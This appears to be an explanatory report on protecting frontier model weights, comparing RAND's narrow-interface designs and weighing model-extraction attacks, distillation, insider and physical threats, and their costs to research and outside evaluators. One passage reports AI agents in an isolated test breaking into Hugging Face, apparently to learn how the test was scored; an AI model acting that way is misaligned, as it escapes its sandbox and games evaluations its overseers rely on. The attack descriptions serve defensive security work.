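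Brown and colleagues also suggest that larger models could shrink a hundredfold or more. Their evidence is a 70-billion-weight model whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked. These experiments don't establish a firm number for frontier models, though a tenfold reduction seems a sensible minimum to assume. The last row of the table, 62.5 GB, is a sixteenth of 1 TB.

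Compression can help the defender too, because text shrinks more easily than weights. Redwood Research describes a scheme in which the company places a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary and trains it to imitate the stronger one. The server then sends only the information needed to correct the weaker model's guesses. If the weaker model gave the next token a 50 per cent chance, sending that token takes one bit, and at 99 per cent it takes about a seventieth of a bit.

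In an optimistic case, Redwood Research estimates that each token would take an average of 0.1 bits, though it says it is "radically uncertain". At that rate, 400 KB could carry 32 million tokens, compared with about 90,000 tokens of plain text. This would greatly help a researcher reading thousands of the model's date calculations, but it would not help with her charts or vectors. Because text would need fewer bits, a company could also tighten the limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and suggests that the most capable models should only answer a weaker model's questions, in a limited number of bits, while the weaker model writes the full text.

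The Redwood Research post estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that an upload limit could fairly cheaply force thieves to break into the building. It estimates a roughly 60 per cent chance that such a limit would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. Its author says he is not a security expert. Both estimates concern servers that handle customers' requests, so they have little direct bearing on a research machine, where a limit should be easier to tolerate.

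He also suggests placing researchers' computers next to the data centre, with restricted connections both to the weights and to the outside world. Large intermediate results could then reach these computers without counting towards the data that leaves the site.

### Alternative C: the isolated network

Under alternative C, the researcher goes to a guarded room and works much as she would on her own machine. She can run any code and see as much output as she likes, because the computers are cut off from the outside, including through USB and Bluetooth. Her date problem is easiest to study here because she can open the checkpoint in her usual debugging software, change some weights by hand and see whether the model now handles February correctly.

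She can leave with what she has learned, but the corrected checkpoint stays in the room. Before the company can deploy it, several people must approve the copy, as RAND requires for every full copy.

This design assumes that people can't carry much information out in their heads or on paper, which is a very safe assumption. If a printed page holds 3,000 characters and each character stands for one 4-bit weight, the model would fill 167 million pages. Someone who memorised a thousand weights a day would need more than a million years to memorise them all.

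A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB, so one successful smuggling trip would leak the whole model, whereas someone misusing the permitted output for a month would leak 1 GB. RAND warns that it may become harder over time to ensure that people aren't carrying digital technology. Watches and hearing aids already contain electronics, and banning hearing aids would not be simple.

For people who work inside a data centre, Redwood Research proposes a single entrance, metal detectors or X-rays on the way out, and groups of five who watch one another. Redwood acknowledges that storage devices without metal might still get through. It hopes the cost would be manageable because few people need to go in for maintenance, but researchers would need to go in every day. If the 50 people RAND allows into the isolated network each left twice a day on 220 working days, guards would have to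 search people 22,000 times a year without missing a storage device.

RAND calls this approach promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but more expensive and harder to scale. The isolated network needs its own processors, which other teams can't use when they are idle. Staff also have to bring in every dataset and software update from outside, and nobody can work from home.

Thiergart and colleagues allow their isolated network to span several sites, including remote offices, joined by encrypted links. Each site would have to follow an applicable part of the construction rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold classified information. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

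### What each design relies on

Alternative A relies on the difficulty of reconstructing weights from a model's outputs. The volume of data required offers little protection, since 12,500 forward calls of 1,000 tokens return as many bytes as the 4-bit model contains. If someone found a practical way to reconstruct the weights, every trusted researcher could copy the model through functions the security team had certified. The company could withdraw the functions, but a thief might still be able to reconstruct the weights from results researchers had already saved.

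Under alternative B, a cleverer attack helps only if it compresses the weights further, obtains more accounts or evades the count. The company can calculate its worst case in advance, and theft is slow enough that someone has time to notice it. But the calculation is only as accurate as the company's guess about how small a useful copy could be. Alternative C doesn't require that guess or a theory of how the weights could be reconstructed, but it depends on guards, locks and searches working every time.

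A company can't simply apply the output limit to the forward and backward calls, because at 400 KB per hour one training step on a 1,000-token example would take 100 hours. It could instead let the researcher's program make those calls from inside the limited machine, so that only her final results leave the machine. A draft by Thiergart and colleagues combines the approaches more thoroughly. It places systems with direct access to the weights in "Weight Enclaves" inside an isolated network. These systems run only digitally signed code that has passed testing, and they send data out through connections with a physical bandwidth limit.

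SL3 is less demanding, since each interface must meet only one constraint. But RAND also requires two independent layers of security at that level, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. A company that lets researchers use the forward and backward calls from their own machines would therefore need a second barrier that still works if reconstruction proves easy. The output limit could be that barrier only if the researchers' programs ran inside it.

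## Can weights still be stolen through or around a narrow interface?

Reviewed functions, the first of the three designs, protect the weights only if nobody can work them out from the model's outputs. When RAND asked its experts how plausible such an attack was, their answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. As a precedent, RAND pointed to COMP128, the algorithm that GSM mobile phones originally used to identify themselves to a network. Attackers could work out a phone's secret key by running the algorithm many times. Today's language models weren't designed to resist this kind of attack either, but an attacker would have far more to recover, since a large model's weights can fill a terabyte and a phone's key is only a few bytes long.

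### One layer of a commercial model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, by sending requests to the company's public API (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). That layer computes *z* = *W* *g*(*p*), where *g*(*p*) is the last internal vector the model computes from the prompt *p*, *W* is the layer's table of weights and *z* is the list of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary.

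In the earlier example of a 500-billion-weight model, *g*(*p*) has 10,000 numbers and *z* has 100,000. The logits can't vary freely, because every list of logits is a combination of the same 10,000 columns of *W*. Someone who collects slightly more than 10,000 lists will notice that each new list is a combination of earlier ones. This reveals the model's width (the length of its internal vectors). The lists also determine *W*, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

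OpenAI's API did not return full lists of logits. The researchers reconstructed them using two ordinary options, one that showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens and one that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
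| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the work and confirmed that all five widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues did not extract the final layers of the other three models, and they deleted the data they had collected. They saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing a model's final layer. In the example model, that layer would hold a billion weights, or 0.2 per cent of the total, and a thief would still lack all the layers before it. The width may have been more sensitive, since it often indicates a model's overall size. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish it for the two gpt-3.5 models.

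OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed was to refuse requests that both adjust the likelihood of tokens and ask for probabilities, which they estimated would make the attack about ten times as expensive. This would not end the attack, because they could also recover logits without seeing any probabilities, as long as customers could adjust the likelihood of tokens. Removing that option would stop them, but customers also use it for legitimate purposes, such as keeping a model's output to a required format.

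The attack would be easier inside a laboratory. RAND's most restricted function may return logits, so a researcher could directly request what outsiders had to reconstruct. If she also had the forward call, which returns the vectors that go into the final layer, she would know that layer's inputs and outputs and could calculate *W* without the unknown mixing. A security team that reviewed the two functions separately might miss this. An output limit would slow her down, since the 10,000 lists total about 2 GB and would take seven months to export at 400 KB per hour.

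### Why the attack stopped at one layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond the final layer. That layer is a single multiplication, but the layers before it alternate multiplications with nonlinear steps, so the same algebra can't separate their weights. Earlier researchers had recovered whole networks, but only small ones built with ReLU, a nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero.

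They list five reasons why those earlier methods fail on commercial language models. The models accept tokens instead of arbitrary numbers, so an attacker can't nudge an input and watch the effect. The models also use nonlinear steps other than ReLU, contain components such as attention that the methods can't handle, are far larger, and return results with limited precision.

RAND's forward call removes the first of these obstacles, because a trusted researcher can send any input vector. It may also weaken the last, if the server returns more precise numbers than a public API would. The other three obstacles remain formidable, but the failure of attacks on public APIs is weaker evidence that an internal interface is secure than it first appears.

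### How much does the backward call reveal?

The backward call returns gradients for the input, which are more informative than outputs. In the one-weight model, the researcher sent in −6 and received −18, so she can divide −18 by −6 to get the weight, 3. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that something similar works on small networks. The paper addresses companies that explain a model's decision by showing which parts of the input mattered most, often by publishing the same kind of gradient.

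For a one-layer classifier of images with 784 pixels, a single gradient query revealed what would otherwise take 784 ordinary queries. Gradient queries can also provably reconstruct a two-layer ReLU network, producing a copy that behaves identically to the original. Such a network behaves like a linear function within each region of possible inputs, and its gradient changes abruptly at the border between two regions. The change reveals the weights of the hidden unit responsible for that border. With *h* hidden units, the number of queries needed grows roughly as *h* log *h*, regardless of how many inputs the network has.

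The proof assumes that the units' lists of weights are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. They can't be independent if a layer has more units than inputs, as the wide middle layers of language models usually do. The proof also covers only two layers, and Milli and colleagues left open whether it extends to three.

For larger networks, they trained a substitute to match the original's outputs and gradients. The substitute's weights need not resemble the original's. For a small convolutional network (a common design for images) trained on handwritten digits, the substitute reached 95 per cent accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. A similar network trained on colour photographs took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 ordinary ones. But for VGG11 and ResNet-18, the largest networks they tried, gradients reduced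 the number of queries only about tenfold, and the target accuracy was lower, at 75 per cent.

The advantage fell from a thousandfold for one layer to a hundredfold for small networks and tenfold for the largest. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and the example model is some 45,000 times larger, which is too far to extrapolate from a handful of image classifiers. The experiments do suggest that smoothing the gradients is a poor defence, because the substitute learned almost as fast when Milli and colleagues averaged each gradient over several slightly altered inputs.

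Recent work makes gradients look more useful to someone training an imitation of a model, but it does not show that they reveal a large model's weights. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, describes MEGEX, an imitation method that needs no training data of its own. Under MEGEX's assumptions, gradients let the imitator make the same training updates as someone who had the original model's weights. RAND's backward call is designed to provide gradients of this kind.

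RAND's two calls are therefore probably safe today against someone who wants an exact copy of a large language model, but only because nobody has published a method that works. On that basis, it is reasonable to give trusted researchers the calls at SL3, provided that the second layer of security doesn't depend on the same assumption. At SL4, RAND asks for continued research and simulated attacks on the interface itself, which would give a company some chance of learning about a new method before a thief uses it.

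### Imitating the model instead of copying it

A thief may not need the weights. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Carlini and colleagues separate two aims that people often call model stealing. Accuracy, the usual aim of distillation, means that the new model does about as well as the original on some kind of task. Fidelity means that it gives the same results as the original for every input.

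A narrow interface can't prevent someone from training a smaller model on the original model's answers, because it exists to provide those answers. Output limits help only a little. With RAND's example allowance of 1 GB per month, a researcher could take out about 225 million tokens of plain English, which is tiny compared with the weights but a large collection of training examples. The backward call gives the researcher even better training material.

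Imitation has drawbacks for the thief, who needs a capable model to start from and enough processors to train it. The imitation may also do badly on tasks that the collected answers don't cover, whereas a stolen checkpoint has everything the original learned, including abilities that its developer hasn't noticed. Carlini and colleagues ask whether extraction attacks threaten companies more than distillation already does. Attacks like theirs don't seem to, but theft of the complete weights clearly would.

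RAND recommends that at SL3 a company detect and block queries that look like distillation. The company should add up each user's activity over many short sessions, and all users' activity over a given period, so that a thief can't hide by opening hundreds of accounts. Distillation is harder to recognize inside the company, because researchers have good reasons to collect large numbers of answers. RAND also warns that an intruder with an employee's password might be able to reset the counters that limit a customer's use.

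### Forgotten copies

All these attacks go through the interface, but going around it may be easier. RAND warns that even if a system's security is otherwise comprehensive, a thief can steal a less secure copy of the weights stored elsewhere. Training may leave behind checkpoints that nobody remembers, and a researcher may forget to delete a temporary copy.

RAND's examples from outside AI show how easily this happens. Uber kept backups of user data in a less secure testing environment, where attackers found them. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including backups of employees' computers, through a link that granted broader access than intended.

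Central storage, which RAND recommends at SL3, prevents new copies of this kind, but a company moving up from SL2 must first find every copy its staff saved under the looser rules. Until it does, a copy may remain on an old server, unprotected by the interface or any other security added around the central copy.

### People who maintain the system

Someone has to update the interface, replace broken machines and recover the system after a crash. RAND's experts described "break glass" access, which lets a few people bypass normal controls in emergencies or for legal requests, and may even give them all the encryption keys. These people may work in operations or the legal department and never work with a model. RAND says it is particularly concerned about this route, partly because staff in some of these departments know little about technology and are easier targets.

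At SL3 RAND relies mainly on the second approval for changes to sensitive code, reviews by security staff, and a programme for detecting insider threats. At SL5 it rules out any alternative way to retrieve the keys. A company that adopts this rule would lose that copy of the model if it lost the key.

An emergency can expose the weights even when every employee is honest. RAND describes attackers who break an important service and wait for worried engineers to connect a debugging device to a network that should have stayed isolated. One expert said that unintended communication with the outside occurs about 300 times a year on classified government networks that test for such leaks. At SL5, RAND would forbid connecting the device even if customers lost service in the meantime. A commercial laboratory would find this very hard to accept, and the rule gives little protection if managers suspend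 it during the first serious outage.

### Flaws in the software

Like any program, the interface can have flaws. Attackers have exploited weaknesses in Ray, a framework that many AI companies use to spread work across machines, to compromise models, read sensitive data and steal computing power. Another flaw, LeftoverLocals, let one program read what another had left in a graphics processor's memory, which could include weights. RAND lists several more flaws in popular tools for running models, and argues that AI infrastructure, a young field, is probably more vulnerable than older kinds of infrastructure.

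At SL3, RAND wants code that handles the weights to be simple and to use as little outside software as possible. The dedicated machines it requires make a flaw like LeftoverLocals harder to exploit. RAND also wants the company to keep a read-only master copy of its security software and frequently compare the running version with it. The comparison would reveal an intruder's changes, but not a flaw that was already in the master copy.

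If the server behind the reviewed functions has a software flaw that lets a researcher run her own code, she gets full access to the weights, and nothing in the design limits how much she can send out. On the limited-output machine she is already allowed to run her own code, so the same flaw helps her only if it also lets her interfere with the output counter. This is a strong argument for counting the data on separate equipment, even at SL3.

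### Cloud and data-centre staff

People with physical access to the machines are another risk. RAND explains that encrypting the stored weights isn't enough, because an intruder can install a device that waits for a legitimate user to decrypt them. In one of its examples, attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed devices to record keystrokes at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer costs $180.

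RAND's SL3 rules require at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route from a public space to the servers. Guards should sweep the premises for intruders frequently, for example every hour, and search thoroughly for unauthorised devices about once a month. The company or a high-end security firm should employ the guards, not the building's owner. SL4 also prohibits devices near the weights.

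RAND says that no third-party service should have access to the weights, yet it lets a company at SL3 keep them on machines rented from a cloud provider. The provider's staff may have no password for the model, but they control the building and the hardware, and the weights sit unencrypted in memory while the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights during use, but RAND doesn't require it until SL4. Below SL4, the company depends on dedicated hardware, its contract and the provider's own vetting of staff.

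### Several layers of defence

RAND assumes that some of these defences will fail. It recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because the most capable states may know of many undisclosed software flaws. If each layer had a one-in-ten chance of failing, two would fail together once in a hundred attempts, four once in ten thousand and eight once in a hundred million.

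Those odds assume that the layers are independent. Two firewalls that run the same software share its flaws, and eight layers that the same administrator can switch off are little better than one. An output limit in separate hardware, managed by a different team from the one that maintains the reviewed functions, would come much closer to what RAND means by independent.

### What remains exposed when the weights are safe

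An intruder who takes over a researcher's account can still use the model on the company's own processors until somebody notices. RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft and imitation of weights, not tampering or the misuse of legitimate access, which it leaves to other work.

A laboratory's research know-how is also exposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems "algorithmic insights". They report that between 2012 and 2023 these insights halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A rival who learned a year's worth of these insights could save a great deal of money.

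Narrow interfaces depend on centralisation, and insights are hard to centralise. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and can leak through what the study calls low-bandwidth channels, such as a conversation or a screen visible to others. A 400 KB per hour limit would let through a page describing a new training method, about 3 KB, in under half a minute. The isolated room doesn't prevent such leaks either, because researchers are supposed to leave with what they have learned.

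Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain insights. Their participants considered several methods that exploit people and poor procedures to be highly feasible, even for the least capable attackers. Strong protection for insights means dividing knowledge among staff and restricting conversations and travel, so they expect it to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does.

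They accept that a company may protect weights more strictly than insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. But weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, so keeping the weights behind an interface also protects those insights, though only a little.

### Should limits on people count AI agents?

RAND's 2024 limits of 100, 50 and 20 refer to people, but laboratories now give much of their work to AI agents, programs in which a model writes code and uses tools with some independence. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal research platform. That doesn't mean all of them can read weights, because an agent, like a customer, needs only inference, and most research tasks don't require it to open a checkpoint.

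Still, a limit of 100 people does little to restrict access if each of them can start 300 agents with the same permissions. RAND's other rules offer some guidance on how to count agents. At SL2 the security team must keep track of the "individuals, devices, services, roles, and processes" that have access to each resource, and an agent is a process. RAND also suggests a hard limit on the "accounts or identities" that receive an output allowance. On this reading, an agent with its own identity counts towards the limit. An agent that uses a researcher's account shares her allowance, but this arrangement conflicts with RAND's SL1 rule against sharing accounts and makes it harder to tell afterwards which of them did what.

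Nevo's calculation about untrustworthy employees assumes that each one decides independently, so it would be a mistake to add 30,000 agents to it. Agents that run on the same model and receive similar instructions may all make the same error or follow the same malicious instructions hidden in a document. For security purposes, they are closer to one employee who has logged in 30,000 times. For the same reason, a second agent's approval of a code change is a weaker safeguard than a second person's, and RAND's rule requires approval by people.

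The output limit scales better to large numbers of agents, provided that it applies to their combined output. If each of 30,000 agents received 1 GB per month, together they could remove 30 copies of the example model every month. A shared limit of 1 per cent of the weights per year allows 10 GB a year, however many agents there are. RAND's alarms for unusual traffic would also need adjusting, because thousands of requests at three in the morning, which would be strange from a person, are normal for an agent.

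Companies can't assume that an AI agent will stay in the environment where they run it. In July 2026, agents in a supposedly isolated OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was scored. A research agent should therefore face the same technical barriers as a human researcher, including on a machine that holds weights.

Agents could also make narrow interfaces easier to work with. An agent can work entirely inside the limited-output machine, read terabytes of intermediate results there, and send its human colleague a page of conclusions. She might then need to look at less of the raw data herself, as long as she can trust the agent's account of it.

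## What research would these interfaces obstruct?

Alternatives B and C both let a researcher run any program on the weights, including a debugger. RAND therefore slightly overstates the problem, taken literally, when it concedes that popular debugging and interpretability software satisfies none of its three alternatives. They do rule out the usual way of working, in which she loads a checkpoint on a networked machine, types a command, looks at the result and decides what to type next. The software could run inside the boundary, but she would then either see much less of its output at her desk or have to work in a guarded room.

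RAND recommends that code handling the weights be simple and use little outside software. Research tools usually import many outside libraries, so a strict security team could ban them altogether, even from alternative B. RAND may have meant the rule only for the company's permanent interface code, which would remove the conflict, but its wording covers research tools too.

### Seven tasks and three interfaces

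The table below uses the 500-billion-weight model from the earlier example, with internal vectors of 10,000 numbers, and assumes it has 100 layers. Times under B assume one person has sole use of a 400 KB per hour connection. RAND says A could support inference, reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning, while B and C run any code. Asterisks mark inferences from those rules, and the data sizes are rough estimates.

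| Task | Data that must leave | A: reviewed functions | B: any code, little output | C: isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Scores for 10,000 answers, 10 KB; the answers themselves, 60 MB | Passes | Passes with scores only; slow with answers (6 days)* | Passes, except tests that need the internet* |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Losses and test scores, 10 KB; under A, also 40 MB of vectors per 1,000-token example | Passes, if the server also updates the weights* | Passes* | Passes |
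| Reinforcement learning | Rewards and test scores, 10 KB; a million long answers, 6 GB | Passes, if the server also updates the weights* | Passes if the grader runs inside; otherwise fails (20 months)* | Passes, except tasks that need the internet* |
| Reading internal activations | Results, 40 KB; raw activations, 1 TB | Fails, except for preset analyses* | Passes if she analyses them inside; otherwise fails* | Passes |
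| Analysing the weights directly | A statistical summary of every table of weights, 12 MB | Fails* | Slow (30 hours)* | Passes |
| Debugging numerical faults | Location of the fault, 1 KB; the values around it, 20 MB | Fails* | Slow (up to 50 hours per look)* | Passes |
| Compressing or merging checkpoints | Test scores, 10 KB | Fails, unless the company adds a function for it* | Passes* | Passes |

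Alternative A suits tests of AI agents particularly well because the evaluator's machine receives the model's text and can run a web browser or a compiler for the model. On an isolated network, someone would first have to copy in every website and tool the test requires.

Training works through narrow interfaces better than one might expect, because the large file it produces doesn't have to pass through them. Hosted fine-tuning services such as Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker suggest that remote training is workable. However, Tinker launched in 2025 with models whose weights were already public, so it did not have to keep them secret.

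Numerical faults are much harder to accommodate. During training, a number sometimes grows too large for its format and turns into infinity, which then spreads through the later layers. If the engineer suspects this, she can write a program that checks each layer and reports the first bad value in under a kilobyte. But often she doesn't know what to look for, so she inspects some values, makes a guess and looks again. One layer's vectors for a 1,000-token text total 20 MB, which take 50 hours to leave the limited-output machine. Meanwhile, a stalled training run may keep thousands of processors idle. Alternative A doesn't help her, because the forward call returns only the final layer's results.

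For compression and merging, the obstacle is RAND's rule that several people must approve every full copy of the weights. The output limit hardly matters, because the new checkpoint can stay in the server's controlled storage. A 4-bit version is a different file that does nearly the same job as the original. If it counts as a copy, a team comparing 40 compression settings would need 40 approvals. A more practical rule would let the server create such files automatically in that storage and delete the failures.

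### A terabyte of activations

The researcher with the date problem wants to find the layer at which the model loses track of February. For this she needs its activations, the vectors that each layer produces while the model reads a question. She has 10,000 questions of about 50 tokens each, or 500,000 tokens in all. One vector of 10,000 numbers, at 2 bytes per number, takes up 20 KB. The total is therefore

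500,000 tokens × 100 layers × 20 KB = 1 TB,

which happens to be the size of the model itself.

The download is slow even if the researcher reduces it by keeping data from only one layer, or only from the last token of each question, where the model is about to answer.

| What she takes out | Size | At 400 KB per hour | With 1 GB per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, every layer | 1 TB | 285 years | 83 years |
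| Every token, one layer | 10 GB | Nearly 3 years | 10 months |
| Last token, one layer | 200 MB | 3 weeks | A fifth of one month's allowance |
| Results of an analysis done inside | 40 KB | 6 minutes | Almost nothing |

To get the last row, she uploads a program that saves the activations on the server and trains a probe for each layer. Each probe is a small classifier that predicts from a vector whether the period in the question crosses the end of February. If the probes work well up to layer 60 and then get worse, the model probably encoded this information and later lost it. The program returns one accuracy figure per layer, about 400 bytes in total.

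She still has to check that this loss causes the wrong answers. Her program copies a vector from the model's run on a question it answers correctly into its run on a similar question it gets wrong, and records how much the answer improves. The program repeats this at 50 token positions in each of 100 layers and averages over many pairs of questions, which gives 5,000 numbers (10 KB). She also exports the best probe, a list of 10,000 numbers (20 KB), and 10 KB of questions that it misjudged. Moving the analysis inside the boundary has reduced the output by a factor of about 25 million.

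The six-minute figure applies only if nobody else is using the connection. If 100 people, RAND's limit for such machines, shared the 400 KB per hour equally, each would get 4 KB per hour, and her results would take ten hours.

Her program also worked because she already knew what to ask. If she had started with no theory about February, she would have wanted to browse, perhaps looking through a few hundred coloured maps of the activations until something seemed odd. If each map took 20 KB, 200 of them would total 4 MB and occupy the connection for ten hours. An AI model inside the boundary could do some of this browsing for her, but it might miss an oddity she would have noticed.

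Some research tools are too large to export through a narrow interface, even when they are finished. A sparse autoencoder learns a long dictionary of patterns and describes each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. An autoencoder with a million patterns of 10,000 numbers each, stored once for recognising the patterns and once for rebuilding the vector, takes up 40 GB at 2 bytes per number. It would have to stay on the server, and anyone using it would need access there.

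Under alternative A, the researcher might ask the security team for a function that returns raw activations. The team should probably refuse, because her 500,000 tokens could be more than enough to calculate any table of weights whose input and output vectors the function returned. A safer function would train a probe on a chosen layer and return only the probe's accuracy. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo imagined a company offering its staff 50 such preapproved interfaces. These would cover a laboratory's routine analyses, but a researcher who invented a new method would have to wait until another interface was approved.

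### What would the inconvenience cost?

Nevo called restricting access "a very painful tradeoff". He accepted that in some sense hundreds of people at laboratories need access to the weights, including model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers. Some employees complained to RAND's interviewers about the prospect of using only predefined code, so he offered the output limit as an alternative.

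He also recognised that the output limit would be annoying. At his example limit of 100 bits per second, a plot sent as a 100 KB picture would take over two hours to arrive. He proposed sending only the underlying data and drawing the plot on the researcher's own computer. Two hundred points, with two 4-byte numbers each, would arrive in about two minutes. He added that people can't meaningfully process more than 100 bits per second, so well-designed infrastructure should leave researchers a lot of flexibility.

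That argument is persuasive for finished results but much less so for exploration. Someone who glances at a map of a million activations takes in very little of it, but she can't tell the server beforehand which part will matter. Her software may also need the data, and it reads far faster than she does. Nevo said it was contested whether some interpretability research needs to read large amounts of the weights freely, and he suggested the isolated room for any research that does.

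Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, makes a stronger claim in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. She said that the extreme division of information typical of US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies. She also doubted that frontier engineers would move to the desert to work next to a data centre. Her remark about productivity concerns limits on what staff may know, whereas a narrow interface lets researchers discuss anything they have learned, so it can't be used to estimate how much RAND's interfaces would slow research. Like the complaints that Nevo heard, it is testimony from someone close to the companies, not a measurement of lost time.

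The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published ten months later is meant to preserve what the task force calls the speed of innovation. It keeps the strictest controls for the Weight Enclaves, the systems with direct access to the most sensitive models. Elsewhere in the isolated network, AI models may write and run research experiments without full human review, as long as the experiments stay in confined environments with few privileges. This division is sensible if most experiments don't need the large model's weights.

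The restrictions would slow interpretability research more. The draft places interpretability research that needs the weights inside the enclaves, along with training and inference. It bans interactive coding there, so even a short program must be tested and signed before it runs. Suppose a researcher normally writes 30 short programs in a day, each prompted by the result of the last. If testing and signing each program takes an hour, she will get through about eight a day. If it takes a working day, the 30 programs will take six weeks.

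RAND's security reviews at SL3 could have a similar effect. If every program uploaded to the limited-output machine counts as a sensitive action, researchers lose most of the flexibility that Nevo wanted to preserve. A company could instead review the machine once and then let researchers run what they like on it, relying on the output limit. That seems closer to the purpose of alternative B.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would also require everyone who uses the isolated network to work from a hardened area, with no wireless devices, normally no windows, and two authorised people present at all times. Training would suffer too, because each enclave has to fit in one facility and any transfer above its output limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this rule may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. As a speculative remedy,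 they suggest reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day on storage devices carried between them.

These restrictions would affect some of a laboratory's researchers more than others. Making a model more capable mostly requires training and testing it, which researchers can do through all three interfaces with some adaptation. To check a model for hidden behavior, researchers may need to inspect its internals repeatedly, without knowing in advance what they will find. The restrictions could therefore slow safety research more than the capabilities research that makes it urgent, which would be perverse.

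The interfaces obstruct safety research less if researchers can develop their methods on small or published models, which RAND's rules don't cover. A researcher could experiment freely with her probes on an open model, then run only the finished program on the restricted one. This works better for developing methods than for discovering behaviour that appears only in the most capable model.

### Access for outside evaluators

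Many companies also ask outside organisations to test their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines what these evaluators need and the risks of providing it. The paper comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It draws on 39 experts, including some from frontier laboratories, and Google supported the project.

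The paper uses three levels of access, taken from work by Jacob Charnock and others. At AL1, or black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts, reads the answers and receives basic documentation. AL2 adds partial access to the model's internals, such as the likelihoods of output tokens, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model. AL3, or white-box access, includes the weights, activations, gradients and training data. Evaluators and developers have not agreed on the minimum access that a proper evaluation requires.

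The case for going beyond AL1 is strong, because an evaluator can try only a limited number of prompts and her choice biases what she finds. Hurel and colleagues also cite Stephen Casper and others, who argue that explanations based only on inputs and outputs may misidentify why a model behaves as it does. If a model fails to give instructions for making a weapon, for example, its text alone may not show whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing would help distinguish the two, and examining its activations might help further.

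Security risks also increase with access. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium when evaluators can only query a model and high when they can read its internals. They rate permission to change the internals as a medium risk for theft but a high risk for tampering, since someone could plant a backdoor or remove safety controls. These ratings are the experts' rough judgements, which the paper calls indicative. The LLaMA leak, which began with copies that Meta gave to outside researchers, is a good reason to take the high rating for theft seriously.

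Yet the definition of AL3 combines two permissions that a company can separate: running calculations on every weight and activation, and copying them off the company's systems. An evaluator may need the first but rarely needs the second, and Alternative B grants only the first. Hurel and colleagues recommend something similar, listing hardware-protected enclaves and "no-export environments" among the defences against model theft. In such an environment, the high rating for reading internals should fall, and a company would have a weaker excuse for offering outsiders only a chat window.

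Much of what evaluators want doesn't involve the weights. This includes the model's unedited reasoning text, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the results of the company's own tests. Hurel and colleagues assign no risk of model theft to system prompts or test results, but they see other risks in releasing them. Weight security isn't a good reason to withhold this material, though a company can have other good reasons.

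RAND's rules would still obstruct evaluators unless a company adapted them. At SL3, RAND tells companies to monitor and block queries that try to get around the model's safeguards or ask about dangerous content. Safety evaluators' work involves sending such queries, often in unusually large numbers. A company could also interpret RAND's ban on third-party services as covering evaluators' own tools, even inside the limited-output machine. And if evaluators count towards the 100 people allowed to use that machine, each one leaves one fewer place for staff.

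An isolated network is even more awkward for outsiders. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, a visitor without the highest internal clearance would need a continuous escort in the hardened area, and the company would log everything she did. An evaluator might accept this for a week of interpretability work before a major release, but would be unlikely to accept it for every test of every version.

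Working on the developer's machine also makes an evaluator less independent, because she has to put her test questions on hardware the developer controls. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions to prevent theft, but this could show the developer exactly how its model will be tested and let it train the next version to pass. Confidential computing might help, because hardware that hides the weights from a machine's operator could also hide an evaluator's questions from the developer. The two sides would have to agree on what the protected program may reveal to each, and the evaluator would need to verify for herself that the machine is running that program.

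## What have AI developers promised?

RAND's recommendations are voluntary, but most leading developers have published their own promises about protecting model weights. Most of these promises concern who may access the weights, and hardly any cover what those people can do once they have access, which is what a narrow interface controls.

The researcher in the first example loads a checkpoint on a machine she controls and can copy it from there. Her employer could promise to limit the number of people with access, limit the copies and the systems that hold them, require a narrow interface, or limit how much data leaves. Limiting the number of people wouldn't stop her from copying the checkpoint if she still had access, and she probably would, because her job is to study the model.

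### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

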